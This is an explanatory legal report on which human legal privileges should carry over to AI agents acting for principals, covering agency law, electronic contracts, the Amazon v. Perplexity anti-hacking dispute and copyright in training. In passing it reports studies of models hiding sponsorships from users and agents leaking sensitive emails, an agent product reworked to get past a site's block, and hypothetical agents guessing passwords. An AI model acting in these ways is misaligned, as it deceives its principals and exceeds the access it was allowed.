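# Which human legal privileges should transfer to AI agents acting for principals

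## How the law treats acts done through someone or something else

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a language model, that pursues a goal through many steps, such as browsing, buying or writing code. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Much of the law on such actions assumes that a human is doing them. People may learn from books, take their skills to a new job and express their opinions, and they often escape punishment for harm they caused without a guilty mind. Courts and legislators now have to decide which of these freedoms and protections apply when an AI agent acts on someone's behalf.

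A developer trains the model behind an AI agent, a deployer offers or runs the agent, and a user gives it a task. One company may fill all three roles, but they are often divided among different parties, which causes much of the legal difficulty.

Suppose a small furniture seller uses an AI agent. The agent logs in to an online marketplace with her password and lists her tables. It reads trade books on timber and joinery, learns pricing methods while handling her sales, and publishes comparisons of her chairs with her rivals' chairs. One day, while trying to meet a sales target, it breaks a law. Hardly anyone would have objected if the seller had logged in, read, learned and published herself, but if she had broken the law herself, a prosecutor would probably have had to consider her state of mind.

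### Freedoms, claims, powers and immunities

Lawyers use "right" to mean at least four different things. The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld separated them in the 1910s, and his scheme is still by far the most widely followed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Rights*.

Someone who has lent £100 holds a claim-right, because the borrower has a duty to pay it back. Someone walking down the street holds what Hohfeld called a privilege, which many later writers call a liberty or a freedom. In general, nobody has a right to prevent the walk, but nobody has a duty to provide it either. (The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright uses both examples.) A power is the ability to change legal positions, as people do when they make a will or appoint someone to sign for them. An immunity protects someone against other people's powers. For example, a neighbour cannot transfer ownership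 of your car by announcing that he has sold it.

A bare freedom to do something gives little protection against interference. The walker's protection comes mostly from the law against assault and harassment. Similarly, the furniture seller may be free to look at a rival's prices while the rival is free to take the page down. Showing that an agent may do something therefore doesn't establish that nobody may block it, which needs a separate argument.

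In this report, a "legal privilege" is a freedom to do something that would otherwise be wrongful, or a protection from liability that others do not get. This is a little wider than Hohfeld's term because it includes many of his immunities as well as his privileges. It excludes ordinary claim-rights, such as a right to wages. It is also much wider than evidentiary privilege, which lets people keep certain confidential communications, such as those with a lawyer, out of court.

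Many familiar rights are made up of several simpler ones. Free speech, for example, includes a freedom to speak or stay silent, claims against censure, and an immunity that prevents legislators from abolishing the rest. Lawmakers could give AI agents one of these without the others.

### Agency between people

The law already has rules for acting through somebody else, most of them made by judges. American courts usually turn to the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of these rules that the American Law Institute published in 2006. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) explains that an agency relationship forms when one person (the principal) shows that they want another (the agent) to act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees. Control means that the principal can give instructions, check the work and end the arrangement.

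Once the relationship exists, an agent has actual authority to do what the agent reasonably believes the principal has consented to. Suppose a boss tells an assistant at three in the afternoon to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning, and says it's urgent. The assistant pays $150 for a courier when others charge $100 and $75. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think the assistant probably had actual authority to do so, because the boss gave a deadline and no budget. In a variant from Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, the boss sets a limit of $100, and an assistant who spends $150 anyway may have to pay the extra $50.

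Actual authority depends on what passes between principal and agent, but an agent can also have apparent authority, which depends on what the outsider sees. If the furniture seller introduces her nephew to customers as her sales manager, but privately forbids him to give discounts above 10 per cent, a customer who gets 20 per cent off can usually hold her to the price. She bears the cost because she created the impression, though she can take it up with the nephew afterwards. She can also ratify, or approve after the fact, a deal he had no authority to make.

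An agent with discretion also has opportunities to cheat. Riedl and Desai imagine a principal who sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for $10,000 and keeps the difference. That breaches the duty of loyalty, which requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job. Kolt writes that the duty forbids profiting from the principal's transactions, helping the other side, competing with the principal, and using the principal's property or confidential information for other purposes. The duty is deliberately broad so that the principal doesn't have to write down every way an agent might cheat. Agents also owe duties of care, disclosure and obedience to lawful instructions.

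The law also protects outsiders. Under respondeat superior ("let the master answer"), an employer pays for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work, even if the employer was careful. That scope can be wide. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a Coast Guard sailor came back drunk from shore leave and opened valves on the drydock that held his ship, and the government had to pay for the damage. Employers are also liable for their own carelessness. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) distinguishes negligent hiring, where the employer failed to check whom it was hiring, from negligent supervision, where it failed to keep a reasonable watch.

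### What breaks when the agent is software

Software cannot form an agency relationship because it cannot consent. The Restatement says that a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, and that "at present" programs are instruments of the people who use them. Kolt reports an apparent consensus on this, but points out that "at present" allows for change and that the Restatement cites only one article in support. Some scholars disagree. Matthew Scherer has argued that agency law assumes agents will be intelligent, use discretion and sometimes go against instructions, all of which describes AI agents well enough. Adrian McCullagh, however, concludes from British, Australian and American law that "AI agent" is only a functional label, since these systems have no legal personality and so cannot assent, hold property or bear responsibility (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on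 Silicon Agents*, 2026).

McCullagh seems right about current law, and more capable software does not change that by itself. AI agents lack the standing to make a promise that a court will enforce against them, and Scherer's point about intelligence does not address that.

The rules on authority carry over better to software. Programmers and users can also give instructions that don't match their wishes, as happened with the assistant and the document. In one case that Riedl and Desai mention, a shopping agent bought a dozen eggs for $31.43 after taxes and fees. A court can still ask what the user had authorised, but it cannot make the software repay the overspend. The idea behind apparent authority carries over best, because it depends on what the principal did and what the outsider believed. For example, Air Canada's customer-service chatbot promised a traveller a fare that the airline's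 policy did not allow, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable for a negligent misstatement. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and did not need to decide whether it was anybody's agent.

AI agents do badly on the duties the law gives agents, which Cheong, Hua and colleagues work through one at a time in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*. One duty is to keep the principal informed, which a human contractor does partly by estimating the bill in advance. The paper cites a study in which the computing an AI agent used on the same coding task varied by up to 30 times between runs, and the models underestimated their own use. Whether an AI agent has taken enough care is hard to judge because there is no profession of AI agents whose ordinary standards a court could consult. Some of the paper's evidence on reliability will age quickly as models improve,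 but its point about liability will last longer. Human agents behave well partly because they have money, reputations and freedom to lose, and an AI agent has none of these.

That leaves the employer's liability for an employee's wrongs. Cheong and colleagues think it fits software poorly, because courts decide the scope of employment by looking at factors such as drunkenness, fatigue and personal motives, which software does not have. A more basic problem is that the employer is liable for the employee's wrong, and it is doubtful that software can commit a legal wrong. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin would deal with software's lack of a mind by holding the people responsible for it to objective standards of conduct. The objection about scope seems overstated, because courts or legislators can write another test if this one does not suit software. Cheong and colleagues themselves accept the underlying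 intuition that liability should sit with whoever is best placed to manage the risk.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) raises the possibility that the customer's legal agent is the company providing the AI agent, rather than the AI itself. Agency law could then still apply, since a company can consent, owe loyalty and pay damages, though it may not want to. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, notes that providers often use their terms of service to cap liability and rule out class actions.

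### Hidden principals

Loyalty would be difficult even for a willing provider. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but Cheong and colleagues describe several parties shaping what the AI does. The company that trains the model sets its underlying dispositions, the company that hosts it sets policies for its use, the application's developer adds instructions and tools, and the user types a request. The user sees only that request.

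Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls the unseen parties who influence an agent "shadow principals". Lee argues that developers have persistent, extensive and obscured influence, though never complete control, over what an agent does while it is supposedly acting for the user, and that agency law today lacks the tools to deal with them. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, also apply the term to platforms and advertisers.

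The harm can occur in an ordinary purchase. Riedl and Desai describe a user who wants an item for under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because the agent's company has a deal with that seller. The user never learns of the cheaper offer. A human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. Cheong and colleagues cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship. In another study they cite, AI agents handed over 124 emails containing sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner described the request as urgent.

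An AI agent should not be loyal only to its user, because it would then help the furniture seller write fake reviews if she asked. Cheong and colleagues warn of such an "AI henchman". Some of the developer's influence is therefore justified, but the seller can fairly object to commercial influence that she cannot see. Human agents may serve more than one principal if everyone concerned knows and consents, so disclosure seems a natural place to begin. Lee also wants to rework the tools of agency law for this purpose rather than abandon them.

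The hidden principals complicate the transfer of privileges because they make attribution harder. Attribution is the legal step of treating an act or a state of mind as a particular person's. Suppose the seller's agent publishes a chair comparison that favours a brand the agent's developer has a deal with. The seller may claim her own freedom to publish, but it is less clear that the bias can be attributed to her.

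### Contracts made by machines

Legislators settled the question of delegation to software for contract formation a quarter of a century ago. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to an action without a person reviewing it. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or looked at the terms, and an electronic agent can also form a contract with a human. Legislators enacted the section almost word for word, as in the Illinois General Assembly's *Automated transaction* and the Massachusetts General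 Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*.

In the drafters' example, a carmaker's computer orders parts when pre-set conditions arise, and a supplier's computer confirms the order and processes the shipment. Contracts need agreement, and agreement seems to need minds. The drafters answered that the intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". They called the electronic agent a tool with no will of its own, and the person who employs a tool is generally responsible for the results. The people who set up the carmaker's computer wanted parts, and that was enough intention for a contract, so nobody had to ask what the computer wanted or understood.

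This worked because the statute removed only one objection, that no human was paying attention at the moment of contracting, and left mistake, the terms of the deal and most other matters to existing law. The drafters also assumed that software would act only within its programming. They foresaw, however, that artificial intelligence might produce electronic agents able to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and they left courts to interpret the definition accordingly. If the furniture seller's agent negotiates a delivery clause that neither she nor the developer thought about, it is harder to say that her intention flowed through the agent than it was with the carmaker, but that is still the best available account of why the clause binds her.

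### Three answers and a test

The contract rule is an example of one way to treat a human entitlement when software acts. The furniture seller keeps her power to make contracts when she uses an AI agent. A privilege can work the same way, staying with the principal and covering what the principal does through the agent. Under this approach, called privilege through the principal, the agent can do no more than the principal could lawfully do through it, and the principal can switch it off at any time.

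Another answer, which goes much further, is that the privilege belongs to the agent itself, whoever its principal is. On one leading theory, rights protect their holder's interests; on the other, they give the holder control over other people's duties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that legislators and courts have extended legal rights to companies and rivers, so they could presumably extend some to AI agents without first settling whether an AI agent has interests or makes choices worth respecting. (Under a separate proposal for law-following AI, they would impose duties on AI agents without granting any rights.) But a privilege of the agent's own might also hold against the principal. If the seller's agent had its own freedom to publish, the seller might need a reason to stop it, which would reduce her control.

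The remaining answer is that the privilege does not apply. Many laws already reserve certain jobs and decisions for humans. Rinehart (2026) points out in *Human-by-Law* that around a fifth of jobs require formal certification, and that over the past year seven American states passed laws requiring humans to be involved in decisions about insurance coverage or reimbursement.

We can often choose between these answers by asking why humans have the privilege and whether that reason holds for an AI agent. Section 10 of the 1999 Act is a good test case. It protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as typing 1,000 when she meant 100. She can get out of the deal if the system gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, and if she reports it promptly, returns the goods and has had no benefit from them. The drafters explained that two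 people can usually sort out a mistake before either acts on it, while a machine may already have shipped the goods.

If the furniture seller's own agent orders 1,000 oak boards instead of 100 from a supplier's system, the protection does not cover her. The drafters limited it to errors that individuals make, and left errors by an electronic agent to any security procedure the parties had agreed on and to the general law of mistake. Half of the reason for the protection still applies here, since the boards may be on a lorry before anyone notices, but the other half does not, because she or her deployer could have set the agent to check large orders with her. On balance, the drafters' limit seems sensible, though this is a judgment.

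Privileges tend to have more than one reason behind them, and people disagree about which matters most. Lawmakers may also have tolerated some freedoms partly because one person can only read, copy or publish so much in a day, a limit that doesn't apply when an agent does the work.

### How a legal rule reaches an AI agent

A fine cannot deter software. Kolt doubts that rewards, monitoring and penalties, the usual remedies for untrustworthy agents, will work directly on AI agents. Any rule about what AI agents may do has to work through the people around them, which it can do in three main places.

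Developers, as Riedl and Desai describe it, typically take a model that has learned to predict text, train it further on examples of preferred responses, and then adjust it using scores from a classifier, which may itself have learned from human judgments. A developer that expects to pay when its agents break the law has a reason to put more of that effort into training them to refuse unlawful requests. Deployers can supervise an agent by keeping logs, capping spending, requiring approval for risky steps, and restricting the interfaces through which it sends requests to other systems. Desai and Riedl emphasize those interfaces, since a shop's system can decline an action it does not permit, whatever the agent attempts. Users write the instructions, and an agent told to "sell more chairs" has far more room to cause trouble than one told to "sell more chairs, and ask me before you publish anything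 about a competitor".

A legal rule creates an alignment-relevant incentive when it rewards or penalises these people in a way that affects whether AI agents act honestly, lawfully and as their principals intend. Section 10 is a small example. A business whose system gives customers no chance to fix an error risks losing the sale, so it has a reason to add a confirmation screen, and the drafters wrote that they intended this. But a rule can also create a harmful incentive. If it excuses deployers that did not know what their agents were doing, it gives them a reason not to check.

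An agent can also cause harm for which no one is held liable. Cheong and colleagues observe that when trainers, hosts and application developers have all shaped an agent's behaviour, an injured person may be unable to prove whose decision caused the harm, particularly without access to the logs. A company can also try to shift the risk onto users through its terms of service, but under the 1999 Act the parties cannot agree to waive the protection in section 10.

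## Using a website on someone's behalf

Before the furniture seller's agent can list a table, it has to log in to the online marketplace with her password. She has permission to use the site because she opened an account and accepted its terms. That permission may not cover software that uses the account for her, particularly if the marketplace has announced that it doesn't want AI agents. On 4 August 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes California, ruled on such a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the main American anti-hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

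### What the anti-hacking law forbids

That law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA). Prosecutors can enforce it, and victims can sue under it. As Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes it, the act prohibits obtaining information by intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorization or beyond one's authorized access.

A plaintiff has to prove every element of the offence. It applies to "whoever" does the forbidden thing, so a person has to commit it, though a company counts as a person. That person has to access a protected computer, which in practice means almost any machine connected to the internet. The access has to be intentional and unauthorized, but the person needn't want to cause damage. The person also has to obtain information, and reading what is on the screen is enough. A company that sues usually has to show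 at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

A large website can usually meet the $5,000 threshold, because the cost of responding to an intrusion counts towards it. In Amazon's case, the trial judge accepted evidence that included the hours employees spent building tools to keep Perplexity's agent out, according to the order as quoted in Briefly's *Amazon wins court order to block Perplexity's AI shopping agent*.

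Authorization has caused far more trouble. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was entitled to use. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the Act, because the information was not off limits to him, whatever his reason for looking it up.

In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result. Power ran a website that brought people's social media accounts together. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, which it used to send promotional messages to their friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power switched to others. The court held that Facebook could withdraw Power's access even though the users had agreed to it, and that Power broke the Act by continuing after the letter. It compared Power to someone who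 borrows the key to a friend's safe deposit box and brings a shotgun to the bank. Once the bank has thrown that person out, the friend's permission is not enough to go back in. The court also said that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the Act.

The user of an AI agent looks rather like the police sergeant, because both have a valid login and the dispute is over how they use it. The company that provides the agent looks more like Power. A lot therefore depends on which of them is accessing the website.

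### Amazon's complaint and the March injunction

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has a built-in AI agent called the Assistant. According to the Ninth Circuit's description in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, when a user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site.

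Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for failing to disclose when Comet was shopping on a real person's behalf, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025). The complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, alleges that Amazon had told Perplexity that agents must act transparently in its store and that Comet was not allowed there. Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and it alleges that within 24 hours Perplexity released a new version of Comet designed to get past it. Amazon also complained about Buy with Pro, an earlier Perplexity tool that allegedly placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, according to Retail Insight Network.

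Perplexity replied that users' login details stayed on their devices and never reached its servers, Insurance Journal (2025) reported. It also argued that an agent inherits its user's permissions, according to Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall*.

That argument failed at first. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continues, barring Perplexity from using its agent in the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. MLex's *Amazon wins injunction against Perplexity AI in US litigation* (2026) reports that she found Amazon had met all four requirements for the order, including that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the user's permission did not replace Amazon's. This follows easily from *Power Ventures* if Perplexity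 is the one accessing Amazon, since Amazon had told Perplexity to stop and had tried to block it.

### The Ninth Circuit's reasoning

The appeals court suspended the injunction while it considered the case, then vacated it. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the central passages. The judges started with the word "whoever". However advanced the Assistant is, they wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They cited a definition from the federal firearms statute that covers individuals, companies and other associations. The general definition for federal law is nearly the same. The Assistant therefore couldn't be the one accessing Amazon.

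That left the user and Perplexity, and the court chose the user, who asks for the item and whose own browser contacts Amazon. According to the court's account of the facts, summarised in The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?*, Perplexity does not communicate directly with Amazon's servers. The judges also distinguished *Power Ventures* on this basis.

The judges found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts read ambiguous criminal statutes narrowly. The CFAA is a criminal statute even when a company sues under it, and the judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to prosecution for using an agent. They also thought an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

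The result seems defensible, but the reasoning has a gap, because classifying the Assistant as a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is. Perplexity is a company, so it can be a "whoever", and the court found that the Assistant relies on instructions from Perplexity's servers. The judges attributed the access to the user because they gave more weight to the user's request and machine than to Perplexity's role in working out each click. Another court could weigh these differently.

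The gap is wider under California's computer crime law, which Amazon also invoked, because that law covers people who cause access as well as those who access a computer themselves. McCarthy reports that the court rejected this claim for largely the same reasons. But a company whose servers supply the directions for navigating a site arguably causes the access, so the opinion looks weaker on this claim.

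The court in effect adopted privilege through the principal. The shopper may use her Amazon account, and she is still the one using it when the Assistant clicks for her. Neither the Assistant nor Perplexity gained its own right to access Amazon.

The judges said they were not creating a new legal regime for AI agents, and they limited the holding to "access" under the CFAA on the record before them. They did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions in other contexts, including under tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as trespass and negligence. They added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

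Amazon asked for a rehearing on 18 August, and the court refused on 10 September. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law rather than hacking law, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could matter because the August ruling relies on a particular account of what each computer did. The case is back before the trial court, which does not appear to have ruled on the amended complaint as of early December 2026.

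### Three ways to build the seller's agent

Suppose the furniture seller lives in California, and her marketplace's terms forbid AI agents. How much the August ruling would help her agent's provider depends heavily on how the agent works.

If the agent runs in her own browser, as Comet does, the ruling fits almost exactly. She is the one accessing the marketplace, so the provider probably has no liability under the CFAA. Her own position is less clear, because the court did not decide whether a user who sends in a forbidden agent has authorization. *Van Buren* helps her because the listings in her own account are not off limits to her, and under *Power Ventures*, breaking terms of use is not enough by itself to create CFAA liability. But if she sent the agent back in after the marketplace had closed her account and told her to stay away, her position would be much closer to Power's.

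If she gives the provider her password and the agent runs on the provider's servers, the ruling protects the provider much less, because requests now go to the marketplace from the provider's computers. Calling the agent a tool doesn't help, because the provider is operating the tool on its own machines. *Power Ventures* probably governs this case, although it does not make the provider liable from the start. The court there accepted that Power could at first have reasonably thought the users' consent was enough. The provider risks liability once the marketplace tells it to stop.

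The provider could still argue that the seller herself logs in when she gives the instruction, wherever the software runs. The argument would draw on the *Cablevision* case, which the law professor Eric Goldman compares with the August ruling in remarks published with McCarthy's article. In that case, a company stored television recordings for its customers, and the court held that the customers made the copies, because they pressed the button. Extending that reasoning to the seller would be a bold reading of the August opinion, though, given how much the judges relied on the user's own computer.

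Goldman also raises a counterexample, *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007). On his reading of the unclear facts, RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying up scarce tickets and kept helping them afterward, for example by relaying their requests through many internet addresses to make them harder for Ticketmaster to block. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman suggests that a provider may become the legally relevant actor if it helps its users enough, though how much is enough remains undefined. Conduct like the 24-hour update Amazon alleges could make a provider that actor, even if the agent runs in the user's browser.

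The seller might instead say only "find me cheaper oak" and let the agent pick the websites. The agent might then find a timber wholesaler she has never heard of, open a trade account in her name, and download the price list, although the wholesaler's terms forbid automated visitors. In the Amazon case the user had sent the agent to a particular store, but here only the software chose the site, and software can't be a "whoever".

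A court could say that the seller intended the agent to visit whatever sites the job required. Contract law similarly treats a carmaker whose computer orders parts unsupervised, and the approach works reasonably well for an ordinary wholesaler. It would not cover an agent that guessed a password, because the seller neither wanted that nor had any reason to expect it. The provider might not have intended the access either, unless it had known of the risk. The statute could then apply to nobody, and the same problem arises in criminal law with the 2026 intrusions by AI models under test.

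In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit thought the CFAA's ban on access "without authorization" probably doesn't apply to pages anyone can view without logging in. An agent that only reads the wholesaler's public price list therefore runs little risk under the CFAA, whether the agent or its principal chose the site.

### User choice against the site owner's control

Several civil liberties and technology groups supported Perplexity on appeal. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organisation, filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) jointly with Mozilla, the research group EleutherAI and others. An amicus brief offers a court arguments from someone who isn't a party to the case. EFF later praised the ruling as legally and technically correct, on the grounds that users, not Perplexity, operate the tool.

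The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free speech centre at Columbia University, were more concerned about who else Amazon's theory would affect. Their brief warned that it would chill journalism and research in the public interest, according to the institute's *Amazon v. Perplexity AI* (2026). A researcher who checks whether a shop charges some customers more than others may well need automated tools, and the shop has a strong motive to object. If seeing the prices requires a login, and a letter from the shop is enough to make the visit a federal offence, the shop can block an investigation into its own pricing. This risk deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about shopping agents.

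Amazon also has commercial reasons to keep rival shopping agents out, whatever it thinks about security. It earns money from sponsored listings, and The Decoder's *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent* points out that AI shopping agents could threaten that business. Amazon also has its own assistant, Rufus, and a tool called Buy For Me that lets people shop from other brands inside Amazon's app. However, an agent that ignores Amazon's sponsored listings may have sponsors of its own.

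Amazon's best argument is about control. In its petition for a rehearing, it said the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for "powerful, fast-evolving, and potentially destructive AI agents", according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). Amazon made more specific complaints in September 2026, when it blocked Meta's AI assistant, Muse. Constantin reports that Amazon accused Muse of not identifying itself, scraping account data, and apparently capturing and storing customers' login details. Meta had already said that Muse can use passwords kept in secure storage but cannot see them. Amazon compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

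The comparison between delivery apps and browser agents is only partly convincing. A delivery app puts its own business between the restaurant and its customers, while a browser agent may do no more than a customer could do herself in the same account. But site operators must deal with fraud, heavy traffic and mistaken orders, and an agent can produce all of these faster than a person. Goldman accepts that site operators need some power to exclude in order to fend off attacks, but expects them to claim more than they need.

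The case for making agents identify themselves is stronger than the case for letting sites exclude them all. The furniture seller loses very little if the marketplace knows that software is placing her order, and the marketplace can then add a confirmation step or look for the right cause when something goes wrong. A human assistant who shops for an employer needn't announce it, as Perplexity could point out, but a human assistant can place only so many orders in an afternoon. Under agency law, an agent may usually keep quiet about having a principal, but if the agent falsely denies having one, and knows the other side would have refused to deal with that principal, the other side can often escape the contract. Amazon similarly alleges that a Perplexity executive falsely denied Comet was "agentic".

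### What providers and users will do in response

The August ruling gives providers a reason to run agents through the user's browser. This helps the seller, who can keep her password on her own computer and watch what the agent does. But a provider could get much of the legal benefit by passing its requests through a small program on her computer while its own servers still made every decision. The marketplace would be no safer, and it would have more trouble telling the agent from the seller. An agent in her everyday browser may also be able to reach her email and bank account, unlike an agent confined to a separate machine. It would be a pity if the law steered developers away from the separate machine for reasons unrelated to safety.

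The more worrying incentive is for developers to disguise their agents. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reports that in November 2025 Amazon added ChatGPT-User, the agent that fetches live web information for OpenAI's ChatGPT, to the automated visitors it tells to stay away. Amazon did this in robots.txt, a file that lists such requests, and could name the agent because it has a declared name. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that these requests are not legally binding. They therefore mostly restrain developers who choose to respect them. A developer whose agent passes for an ordinary shopper avoids being named at all. If the market rewards this, developers have a reason to build agents that conceal what they are, even though people need to trust them.

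One remedy would be to link the two obligations, so that agents must identify themselves and sites can't turn them away merely for being agents. The August ruling imposes neither obligation. It frees Perplexity from one kind of liability, at least for now, but doesn't require Amazon to serve Comet's users. Amazon can still put up technical barriers, as it did with Muse. Requiring sites to admit agents would be a much larger step, and site owners, especially small ones, could fairly ask who will pay for the extra traffic.

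Treating the agent as a tool also moves legal exposure towards users. The court wanted to protect them from prosecution, but its reasoning treats them as the ones who access the site. When Amazon blocked Muse, its users saw a popup stating that an unauthorized agent's continued access violated conditions "to which our customers have agreed". The seller could lose her marketplace account, and with it much of her income, because of a step determined by her provider's servers. She can't easily prevent this because she probably hasn't read every site's terms and can't see how the agent presents itself. Her provider can read the terms and see how the agent presents itself. The tort claims that the Ninth Circuit left open could shift some of the cost back to providers, as could a contract in which the provider agrees to cover its users' losses.

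## Learning from copyrighted works

If the furniture seller's agent can open a page, it can also copy what is on it. The seller read her trade books on timber and joinery without asking anyone's permission. The model behind her agent has very likely learned from books too, and the agent keeps reading whenever she gives it a task. Many copyright owners think AI companies need permission for this. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) cites a count of 97 American copyright suits against AI companies by late March 2026.

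### Why reading infringes nothing

American copyright law gives authors control over a few acts, mainly copying a work, adapting it, distributing copies, and performing or displaying it in public. Reading isn't one of these acts, and it doesn't count as copying because the statute defines a copy as a material object that holds the work, which excludes a reader's memory.

Anyone may use ideas, facts and methods, but copyright usually protects the words that explain them. In *Baker v. Selden* (1879), the Supreme Court held that the copyright in a bookkeeping manual did not cover the bookkeeping method it explained. The furniture seller can therefore learn dovetail joints from a manual, sell dovetailed drawers and teach an apprentice to make them without owing the author anything. If she retypes a chapter for her website, she infringes, even if she does so from memory and thinks the words are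 her own. In 1976 a court held that George Harrison had infringed the copyright in an earlier hit by subconsciously copying it in "My Sweet Lord".

People are free to learn from copyrighted works for several reasons. New work depends on old work, and nobody could enforce a charge for reading without watching people read. Authors also lose little, since someone has usually paid for the copy and one reader can write only a limited number of books.

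### Where a machine makes copies

Software cannot read anything without copying it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a case three authors brought against the maker of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup traced the copies Anthropic made. To build a permanent library, the company downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and later bought millions of printed ones, cut off their bindings and scanned them. To train a model, it copied selected books into a working set, cleaned up the text, and converted it into tokens, the numbered fragments of words that a language model processes. The training process then copied those tokens repeatedly.

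Courts disagree about what remains in a finished model. A model stores numbers that encode patterns in its training text, rather than files that can be read as books, but models can sometimes reproduce long passages. In Bartz v. Anthropic, the plaintiffs said that Claude held compressed copies of their books, and Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that they were right.

An agent makes more copies when it carries out a task. If the seller asks how to fix a heavy oak top to its frame without splitting it, the agent may fetch a web page or open a file and load the text into the model's input. Some agents also cut documents into pieces and store them in an index for later questions. The answer may contain another copy, depending on whether the agent returns a link, a summary, or the author's paragraph word for word.

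*Fair Learning* (Lemley and Casey, 2021) points out that copying at an intermediate step can infringe, even if the copies are kept out of sight. Copyright liability is also strict, so a company that reasonably but wrongly believed it had a licence is still liable. Anyone who wants a machine to have a human reader's freedom to learn from copyrighted works therefore needs a defence, which in the United States is usually fair use.

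### The four fair use factors

Fair use excuses copying that would otherwise infringe copyright. The defendant has to prove the defence, and judges weigh at least four factors. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (Bibas, 2025), the judge decided all four, and each side won two.

Ross Intelligence, a start-up that built an AI search engine for lawyers, asked to license material from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service. Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor. Ross then bought about 25,000 memos from a company whose lawyers had used Westlaw's headnotes (short summaries of the points of law in a judgment) to write legal questions, and it trained its engine on the memos. Judge Stephanos Bibas compared each of 2,830 headnotes with the questions and the judgments, and found that the lawyers had obviously copied 2,243 of them.

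The first factor in the statute is the purpose and character of the use. Judges ask whether the use was commercial and whether it was transformative, meaning that it had a further purpose or a different character from the original. Ross's customers never saw the headnotes, because Ross had turned them into numerical data. Courts had excused similar hidden copying in earlier cases about computer code. Bibas distinguished those cases because the rivals there had to copy the code to reach the unprotected ideas underneath, while Ross could have written its own questions or hired someone to do it. He concluded that Ross had used the headnotes commercially, to build a tool for much the same job.

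The nature of the work favoured Ross, because copyright protects highly creative works more strongly and a headnote takes less creativity than a novel. The amount used also favoured Ross, because this factor depends on how much the copier makes available to the public, and Ross showed its users only the judgments.

The market-effect factor favored Thomson Reuters, because Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and it largely decided the case. Bibas also thought it enough that the copying could affect a potential market for data to train legal AI.

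### Schoolchildren and market dilution

Bibas stressed that Ross's engine did not generate new text. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on models that do generate new text, and disagreed sharply about whether training resembles human learning.

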